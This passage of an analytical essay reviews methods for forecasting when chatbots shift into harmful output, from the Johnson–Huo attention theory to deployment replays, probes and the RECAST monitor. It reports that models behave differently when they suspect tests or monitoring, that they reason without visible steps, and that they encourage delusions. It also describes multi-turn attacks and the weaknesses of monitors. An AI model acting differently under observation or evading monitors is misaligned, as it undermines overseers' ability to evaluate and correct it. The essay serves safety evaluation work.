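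A check on the generated text is more informative. Johnson and Huo had the six smaller models write 300 tokens in answer to each of the three questions and a factual control question. Claude then labelled the resulting 704 sentences as desirable or undesirable, and its labels agreed perfectly with labels assigned by hand. For the three contested questions, the text and the vectors agreed in 16 of 18 cases. The February paper describes this as agreement on whether undesirable output appeared, but the May paper describes it as agreement on whether undesirable output came first, which is a much stronger claim. "Undesirable" also included off-topic and degenerate text. Small models often start repeating themselves under greedy decoding, so always predicting some undesirable text would probably have scored well too.

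Both disagreements involved negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the false claim, so its vector is close to D although its meaning belongs with B. This could be a serious weakness in practice, because a good reply to someone with a delusion often has to mention the delusion to reject it, and a monitor based on these vectors might flag that reply as the start of a flip.

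The test also provides little evidence about when a delayed flip will happen, because only five of the 18 cases in February were not immediate. The estimates are imprecise too, with only six phrases per basin. When Johnson and Huo resampled the phrases, the 95% interval for the prompt's preference between B and D included zero for many pairs of model and question. They rely instead on the consistency across models, since all six leaned towards the undesirable basin on the flat Earth and on vaccines. But the results may be consistent only because similar models have learned similar things.

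A stronger test would use hundreds of questions, about half of them leading to a delayed flip or no flip. People who don't know the forecasts would mark where the text goes wrong. The test should also include post-trained models, since none of these seven had post-training.

### Inside Pythia-12B

Johnson and Huo also followed the competition between B and D through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B. At each layer they computed

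x = C · (D − B),

where C is the average vector over all the tokens of the conversation so far. A positive x favours undesirable output. For the flat-Earth question, x was slightly negative in the first few layers, turned positive at about the third and ended at 405 times its early size. For the other contested questions, it grew at least 327-fold. For the control question, about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold.

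The control is useful because if x grew only because the vectors got longer, it should have grown about as much in the control. But there was only one control question, and dividing by a starting value near zero makes the ratios unstable. If x ends at 4.05, it has grown 405-fold from a start of 0.01 but only about 40-fold from 0.1. Also, any model that settles on an answer has to separate the alternatives somewhere between its first and last layers, whether or not attention works as Johnson and Huo describe.

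They conclude from the negative early values that the model would have given the desirable answer if forced to answer at layer 2. But Pythia predicts its next token from the vector at the last position, not from an average over the conversation.

"Fusion-fission" in the paper's title refers to how tokens group together and separate as they pass through the model's layers. Johnson and Huo fed in the question's five tokens along with 60 from the sample phrases, and counted how many belonged to the largest cluster of similar vectors. The cluster had 12 tokens at the input, 63 after one layer, 31 at layer 8, all 65 from layer 17 to layer 28, and 15 at layer 35. They compare this to animal groups that merge and split, but n* doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. Vectors inside language models also often share a large common component, which can make unrelated tokens look alike.

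It is also unclear whether D − B is a new discovery. Other researchers had already found a "refusal direction", along which a model's internal state differs between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Johnson and Huo report that the two directions are almost at right angles for the control question, with a cosine of 0.04, but that the cosine is between 0.38 and 0.65 for the contested questions. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so D − B and the refusal direction overlap considerably in the cases that matter for safety.

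### Random weights and temperature

In the simulated layer with random weights, the noise in the attention matrices had a standard deviation of about 0.009, compared with main entries of 1. Most runs flipped one step later than attention alone would predict.

The close match came from two larger effects that cancelled out. Adding the residual stream alone moved the flip from step four to step two, and adding normalisation then reversed that change. The effects might not cancel in a trained model, and an error of two steps is large in a forecast of four.

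Another test examined how output changes with temperature. Johnson and Huo reduced their theory to an equation for x with a random term that grows with temperature:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + λxₙ(1 − ρxₙ) + noise.

Here λ sets how strongly each step pushes x towards D, and ρ limits its growth. Equations of this kind can settle down, cycle or behave irregularly. The researchers split generated text into sentences, grouped those with similar wording and labelled each text by its pattern, from "frozen" repetition to "noise". With Pythia-12B, the output on a flat-Earth question became steadily less regular as the temperature rose. With Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), the output was frozen at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.4 but more varied at lower and higher ones.

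One would expect the first pattern from any language model. The second is more surprising, but it consists of a single label at each of 11 temperatures, and a few unusual samples could have produced it. Johnson and Huo count both patterns as support, but a noisy equation with adjustable constants can fit either. The labels also describe how repetitive the text is, which has little to do with whether it is harmful.

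### Matching the published audits

Outsiders can't compute B, D or C for closed models such as ChatGPT, so Johnson and Huo instead compared the formula with CCDH's two audits.

They match four features of *Fake Friend* to parts of the formula. Harm rates differed by topic, from 44% for self-harm to 66% for eating disorders. A small change to a refused request could get an answer, later answers were more severe, and some prompts gave mixed results when repeated. These findings fit the formula, but they also fit almost any other explanation. Harm rates would differ by topic if a developer had trained the model more carefully on some topics than on others. Later answers were also more severe partly because of what the researchers chose to ask next.

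One could also fit the formula to any of the harm rates in *Killer Apps* after the fact by assuming that each product's vectors lay in the right places. Such a fit is weak evidence for the theory, because no result would have contradicted it.

In one quantitative part of the comparison, Johnson and Huo computed how strongly each of eight prompts from the case studies in *Fake Friend* favoured D over B in Pythia-12B. The results indicated an immediate flip for all eight, which would happen by chance once in 256 tries. But case studies in a report on harmful answers probably involve harmful answers, so a rule that always predicted harm would also have scored eight out of eight.

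CCDH's data allow a better test, because GPT-4o gave consistently safe answers to some prompts and mostly harmful answers to the rest. If the formula gave different signs for the two groups, that would be evidence that it captures something about a commercial model. But it would still only predict which prompts get harmful answers, not when a chatbot that has been answering well will start giving harmful ones.

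### The Stanford logs

The largest test uses the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 people who reported harm. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages and estimated how the odds of an undesirable message depend on the conversation before it. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double when the predictor rises by one unit.

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
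| Undesirable share of the conversation so far | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| User's last message undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

Johnson and Huo present this as confirming predictions they posted in April 2025, eleven months before the logs were released. They predicted that earlier undesirable text brings a flip closer and matters more than length, that an undesirable message from the user is a strong trigger, and that undesirable output persists once it has begun.

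Only the claim about persistence appears as a prediction in the main text of the April 2025 preprint. There Johnson and Huo considered one attention head producing one reply, and did not discuss a user's later messages. The effect of earlier undesirable text follows from the preprint's formula, since text that favours bad output lowers n*. The special role of the user's last message is harder to derive from the formula, which adds up earlier text without regard to its order. As for length, Johnson and Huo attributed flips to attention thinning out as good words accumulate, which suggests, if anything, that a long run of good output should become risky. The preprint also didn't specify the regression, so the variables were chosen after the data were public.

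#### Do the odds ratios share a scale?

The argument depends on the order of the three odds ratios, which means little unless their units are comparable. The user's last message is either undesirable or not, while the undesirable share can take any value from 0 to 1, and the paper's main text does not state what counts as one unit of the share. If 4.73 compares a share of 0 with a share of 1, then a rise of ten percentage points multiplies the odds by only 4.73^0.1, or about 1.17. A single undesirable message from the user would then matter much more than a moderate difference in the share.

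Even on a common scale, the difference between 4.73 and 2.70 would be barely significant, since the intervals overlap. With just 19 participants, the usual methods also tend to give intervals that are too narrow.

Johnson and Huo argue that their result for length rules out any explanation in which a chatbot wears out over a long conversation. But they estimated the effect of length while holding the undesirable share constant. If long conversations go wrong because undesirable replies gradually accumulate, holding that share constant hides the effect of length. Moore and colleagues did find that romantic messages and claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations.

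#### Differences between conversations

The undesirable share could also predict the next message without influencing it. Suppose that half of all conversations are about cooking, where 5% of replies are undesirable, and half are about a delusion, where 50% are. Suppose also that each reply is independent of the ones before it. If a conversation has no undesirable replies after ten, it is almost certainly about cooking, and the chance that the next reply is undesirable is about 5%. If five of the ten were undesirable, the conversation is almost certainly about the delusion, and the chance is about 50%. The odds differ by a factor of about 19, although the chatbot's behaviour did not change during either conversation.

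Johnson and Huo allowed for messages from the same person being related, but this adjustment mainly corrects the margin of error and doesn't remove stable differences between people or topics from the odds ratio. One participant supplied 31% of all the messages in the logs.

They dismiss this kind of explanation, which they call "topic-stickiness", because they think it requires the first two odds ratios to be about equal. That is doubtful, as the cooking example shows, because the share of undesirable replies over a whole conversation can indicate its topic much better than one message can. A sticky topic could therefore easily produce the larger odds ratio for the share.

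Another of their analyses, which deals with the problem better, shuffled the labels within each conversation 100 times. The correlation between each chatbot message's label and the previous one's was 0.09 in the real order and averaged −0.07 in the shuffled orders. Shuffling doesn't change how often each label appears in a conversation, so differences between users can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that undesirable replies come in runs.

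The comparison with shuffled results is weaker evidence of what causes the runs. A user may discuss a delusion for an hour and then ask about dinner, which would also put the undesirable replies next to each other. Labelling mistakes may also cluster, as in Mehta and colleagues' analysis. The correlation is small, and the gap is about 37 standard deviations of the shuffled results because the sample is enormous.

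Johnson and Huo acknowledge that this test uses the Stanford labels, not vectors from inside a model. It therefore can't show that B·D was larger than B·B in any of these conversations, or that the output flipped for the reason they give. Mehta and colleagues described nearly the same logs with influences that fade smoothly from turn to turn, and needed no threshold.

#### History or the latest message?

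In the regression, the conversation's history has a larger odds ratio than the user's last message, but Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest message. These results are less contradictory than they look because the studies used different measurements. Lu and colleagues represented each message by a vector of its whole meaning, which also contains a lot of information about the kind of conversation it belongs to. Johnson and Huo reduced each message to a yes or a no, which leaves much more for the history to explain. Lu and colleagues also measured an internal state in conversations with simulated users, while the Stanford labels describe what the chatbots wrote to real people.

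The Assistant Axis result still poses one problem for the formula, because C gives every token in the conversation the same weight. After 100 messages of equal length, the latest contributes only 1% of the average. If the latest message usually determines how a model responds, C is a poor summary of the conversation. Johnson and Huo could test this by giving recent messages more weight and checking whether their forecasts improve.

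### An independent study of GPT-2

*Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (Bhattacharjee and Lee, 2025), which came from outside Johnson and Huo's group, examined an earlier version of the theory, in which tokens interact like magnetic spins. Bhattacharjee and Lee used GPT-2's trained matrices, which Johnson and Huo's formula leaves out. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, they calculated how strongly the head should favour a right answer over a wrong one on 20 simple prompts, such as choosing between "Berlin" and "Rome" as the capital of Germany. They then compared this with the whole model's preference.

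The best head had a correlation of −0.70 with the model's actual preference, so it tended to push against the right answer when the model as a whole favoured it. Bhattacharjee and Lee call this the first strong empirical evidence for the theory, but they had 144 heads to choose from. If the heads were independent and none had any real relationship with the output, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one correlation this strong.

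They also tested whether the head affected the output by removing it for the prompt "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". GPT-2 already scored the wrong answer, "omnivores", 0.85 points above the right one. Removing the head widened the gap to 0.88, while removing a different head, chosen as a control because it predicted little, widened it to 1.72. They claim in the abstract that removing the best-matching heads shifted the output as the theory predicts, but in this experiment removing the head they had singled out caused almost no shift.

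Bhattacharjee and Lee conclude that the output comes from many heads, some of which work against each other. This makes it harder to justify replacing a whole model with one effective head, as the formula does. Their study involved no flips and didn't test n*, so it provides little support for forecasts of harmful output, although Huo and Johnson cite it as independent work that builds on their own theory.

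### A "foreseeable engineering risk"?

In July 2026 Huo and Johnson argued that their results make a broad class of AI failures a "foreseeable engineering risk" rather than inherently unpredictable, and that this has implications for how courts assess harm. They link the phrase to a legal commentary on chatbot errors, which they also cite as an example of lawyers using their theory, so the commentary is not independent support for it.

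Whether the claim is right depends on what has to be foreseeable. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, not when it would happen. By that standard, such failures are clearly foreseeable by now, given OpenAI's own statements about its safeguards and the results of the audits. A company that releases a chatbot today can't plausibly say that nobody could have expected it to encourage a delusion.

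But this conclusion doesn't need the formula. A car maker can know that some brakes will fail without being able to calculate which journey they will fail on. The formula would matter for the stronger claim that a developer could have known a particular conversation was about to go wrong and should have stepped in. Supporting that claim would require forecasts made from a commercial chatbot's internal vectors before the replies appeared, along with a measured rate of false alarms, and none of the six tests supplies these.

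Basing the legal argument on the formula could even weaken that argument. If a plaintiff argued that harm was foreseeable because n* predicted it, the developer could point to the five delayed cases, the problem with negation and the lack of any test on its own product's vectors. The developer's own safety reports and the record of earlier incidents would be much harder to dispute.

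## Other ways to anticipate a shift, and where they fall short

Developers mostly look for undesirable output with simpler tools than the attention formula. They test a model before release, replay old conversations through it, and run monitors once people are using it. Testing and replaying mainly measure the rate of bad replies. Monitors are meant to identify the conversations at risk, and some are also meant to predict when the shift will happen.

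### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and none goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At that rate, a billion real conversations would contain about 300,000 failures.

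Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take 3 million conversations with no detected failures. The developer would also need a reliable grader, because one that misses half of all failures doubles the bound.

The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Many tests send a single message, so they can't find a shift that takes several turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of harmful chatbot behaviour, partly addresses this by adding 229 conversations of two to five turns from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT. In each, the first violation came after the opening turn. A new model's score on these conversations is better evidence about shifts than its score on opening messages. But the conversations are far shorter than Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT, which ran to a million words.

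### Extrapolating from the worst questions

Counting failures can hide large differences in risk between questions. If one question gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and another once in a billion, both will probably pass a test that asks each question once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each question, then extrapolated from the highest probabilities in a small test to the highest ones at the scale of real use.

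Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the upper tails of many different distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for a transformed version of the probabilities. This gives

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

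where they estimate C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions should then get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although no question in the test did so more than once in 10,000. The forecast is somewhat sensitive to the test results. If the worst of the 1,000 questions had gotten a harmful answer once in 20,000 tries, the forecast would be about once in 160.

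Jones and colleagues mainly tested this on older Claude models, using generated questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, their forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes and models, the forecasts were that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the worst ones.

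A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten is still much more useful than a test result of zero. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation to work out. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

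The method relies on people asking the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 10,000 test conversations to a billion real ones is a factor of 100,000. Within those limits, the method forecasts a rate and shows which of the tested questions are the most dangerous.

Testing a chatbot with standalone questions doesn't show when its behaviour will shift during a conversation. A tester could adapt the method by stopping a long conversation at every turn, regenerating the next reply a few hundred times and recording how often it was harmful. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 would reveal a growing risk long before most users saw a bad reply. But this would be expensive, because measuring a probability of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of replies at each turn.

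### Replaying real conversations

Test questions differ from real ones, so OpenAI uses real conversations as the test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of bad replies is used to forecast the share after release.

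OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) simulated deployment to forecast the behaviour of several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although it had improved the replay software after the model's release. The paper reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, that would be a forecast of about 7 or 15.

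The replay also correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7.

Assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one gave much better predictions than the difficult prompts did. For GPT-5.4, the replay beat this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which OpenAI emphasises because large changes matter most. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so it can't rely on the replay only in those categories.

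The results are weakest in the categories that matter most for vulnerable users. The table gives the rates of bad replies per 100,000 for three such categories and for the category with the largest error.

| Category | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
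| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. In all four categories, the previous model's rate was closer to the true rate than the forecast was, and the forecast predicted a change in the wrong direction. Williams and colleagues instead judge direction by comparing replays of both models, and by that measure they got the direction right for self-harm. The errors for self-harm and mental health may also be partly chance, since a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is only about 26 bad replies in 700,000, but the threefold error for emotional reliance is too large to be explained by chance.

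Most of the large errors seem to have a technical cause. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, some rates still differed greatly from the real ones, so changes in what users wrote could not be the reason. The replay software wasn't generating replies exactly as ChatGPT does. They estimate that without this problem the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They say they have since fixed the suspected main cause, so later forecasts may be considerably better.

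The replay has a more basic limit as a test for shifts, because the new model writes only one reply per conversation and an older model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose a new model tends to flatter users from the third turn, and this flattery makes its replies at turn 30 worse. A replay at turn 30 would start from the older model's less flattering replies and could miss the problem. This is a realistic concern because, in the logs of harmed users, a chatbot's own earlier output had the most lasting influence on what it wrote next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but that may hold only for overall rates and not for the few conversations that turn delusional.

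The published forecasts are only rates. Sorting the same replayed conversations by subject would show which kinds are at risk, and sorting them by length would show whether bad replies become more common as conversations get longer. Either analysis would require a grader for the behaviour, and OpenAI had none for flattery in its release tests when it updated GPT-4o.

Replaying conversations still misses very rare failures. OpenAI reports a detection limit of about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

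Outside researchers can also use a version of the method without OpenAI's logs. In a companion post, OpenAI describes replaying about 100,000 WildChat conversations through five of its models. The estimated rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat replays picked the better of two models 64% of the time. This is impressive given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, but an auditor could not rely on it to choose between two similar models.

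### Models that recognise tests

A large and realistic test can still mislead if the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

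There are signs that recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. Anthropic looked for such an effect inside Mythos 5.2. An automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

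If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a forecast based on test results can be far too low. Suppose that a model gives harmful replies 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, its failure rate would be about 0.14% in tests and 0.96% in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.14% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

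A test that finds no undesirable output is also weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. If it suspected a test in 9,600 of 10,000 conversations, only the other 400 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. With no undesirable output in those 400, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.75%, which is 25 times the bound from all 10,000.

It is less clear that this problem affects tests for delusion or self-harm. In their mental-health audit, Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the simulated patient as a test. A shift could also come from the way a model processes a long conversation, in which case suspecting a test might make little difference. The effect is probably larger for behaviour such as cheating on a task, where the test is obvious.

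Replaying real conversations avoids most of the usual clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests. This is a good reason to prefer replays to conventional tests where both are possible. A newer model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed, so developers will have to repeat the check.

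### Why most alarms would be false

Tests can also miss failures that only arise in new kinds of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff tried a model built for long tasks and saw failures that none of the pre-release tests had covered. The company paused access, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited use.

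A live monitor scores either the text or the model's internal state and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Unlike a test, it can flag a particular conversation, and perhaps the moment before the conversation goes wrong. But false alarms are already a problem when a monitor flags whole conversations, and they are a bigger problem when it flags single turns, because so few turns come just before a shift.

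Suppose that one turn in 10,000 comes just before a shift. A monitor catches 99% of these turns and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million turns:

| | Turns | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Just before a shift | 100 | 99 |
| All others | 999,900 | 9,999 |

About one in 100 alarms is right (99 of 10,098). For half of them to be right, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 10,000 ordinary turns.

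A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about half of the alarms it confirmed would be correct. But two monitors are likely to make many of the same mistakes, because a harmless message that triggers one, such as a novelist's question about poison, will often trigger the other.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Sending a message to a slower, more careful model has little downside, so a developer could accept 99 false alarms for each real one. Fewer would be acceptable if each alarm led to a phone call to a relative or the police. False alarms also add up over a conversation. At a rate of 1% per turn, 63% of safe conversations would trigger at least one within 100 turns, so people who talk to a chatbot for hours would get most of the interruptions.

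Some monitors also rely on the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which may be becoming less reliable as evidence. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, conclude that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. This matters less for monitors that read the reply, because a reply that confirms a delusion must do so in visible text. But those monitoring the model could still lose an early sign that would otherwise appear in its reasoning before the reply.

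### Detection and early warning

A monitor that recognises a failure very well may be useless for predicting one. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a failure whose start is easy to locate, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it runs out of space.

They trained probes on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A probe is a simple formula that turns the residual stream at one layer into a score for each token. They set each probe's threshold so that about 5% of healthy replies would trigger an alarm, then checked whether the first alarm in a failing reply came before or after the repetition began. The table shows the results for probes that leave the model unchanged.

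| Model | Replies that got stuck | First alarm came before the repetition | Same, for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 | 284 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 315 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

All three probes were almost perfect by the usual measure, AUROC, scoring above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A rule that only checked whether a reply had reached the length limit scored at least 0.998, although it could never warn of a failure in advance. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a monitor gives anyone time to act.

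The warnings were also less reliable on prompts from sources left out of the training, where the share of timely first alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

Even in the best of these results, the Apertus test, only about a quarter of the alarms were both correct and in time. Across about 3,650 replies, the probe gave about 76 timely warnings, 40 late ones and roughly 200 false alarms. Repetition affected 3% of those replies, making it far more common than the harmful replies in OpenAI's data. De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work, and its early signs may be easier or harder to find than those of repetition.

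They also criticise how other researchers score their monitors. Some count an alarm in the first unsafe sentence as equal to an earlier one, and others give early alarms no credit. The published results can't be compared until researchers report when each alarm came relative to the first bad word.

### Warnings several turns ahead

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, come closest to forecasting a harmful turn. Their system, RECAST, reads only the text, so it can work with closed models such as ChatGPT. It converts each exchange into a vector, then combines recent exchanges with older ones that have become relevant again. It uses this combination, and how it has changed since the previous turn, to estimate how likely the first unsafe reply is to come in one turn, two turns, three turns, or later. It raises an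 alarm if the chance of an unsafe reply within three turns is above one half.

RECAST gave a warning before 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. Lowering the warning threshold to 0.3 let it catch 91.8% of failures, 3.32 turns ahead, but raised the false-alarm rate to 18.6%. In conversations of eight turns or more, it caught 93.2% of failures, but the false-alarm rate rose to 19.3%. RECAST added only about 50 milliseconds per turn.

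This forecasts when the shift will happen, and two turns is enough time for a developer to change the next reply. But half of the conversations in the data set were harmful. If the false-alarm rate is the share of safe conversations that trigger an alarm, about 88% of alarms would be correct with that mix, but fewer than 1% would be correct where one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong. The true figure might be higher, because Lin and colleagues deliberately wrote safe conversations that resembled the harmful ones, and an ordinary chat about recipes should cause fewer false alarms.

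All the harmful conversations were also deliberate attacks, in which someone splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking steps. An attacker follows a plan, so the early steps contain information about the later ones. Someone who slowly comes to believe they have discovered new physics has no such plan, and their next message may depend on what the chatbot has just written. RECAST might work much less well on such conversations.

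RECAST's practical benefit over existing defences is also unclear. Interrupting conversations after an alarm reduced the average attack success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%, while a defence that uses the conversation's history but makes no forecast reduced it to 45.7%. Adding a separate filter to RECAST reduced the rate to 40.4%, so the two approaches seem to catch partly different attacks. In the paper's detailed example, about car theft, the alarm comes at turn 5 and the unsafe reply at turn 6. The paper describes this as a warning two turns ahead, but the alarm leaves time to change only one reply.

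*PsychoPass* (2026) attempts the easier task of predicting which attacks will succeed, based on how the vectors for successive messages move relative to one another. Its AUROC was 0.70 with all six turns and 0.67 without the last. Much of the signal was already present by the second or third turn, which is encouraging for early warning. But an AUROC of 0.67 means that a conversation that will go wrong scores higher than one that won't only about two times in three. This could help a developer decide which conversations to check first, but it is far too weak to justify interrupting any of them.

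Some protections don't need an accurate forecast. Activation capping acts whenever the model's internal state moves too far from the assistant character, whether or not a harmful reply would have followed. For a shift within a single reply, a monitor that only detects harm is enough if the user can wait while it checks the text. Holding back text helps less when the shift happens over many turns, because each reply may look acceptable on its own. By the time one is plainly harmful, the user may have believed the earlier ones for weeks.
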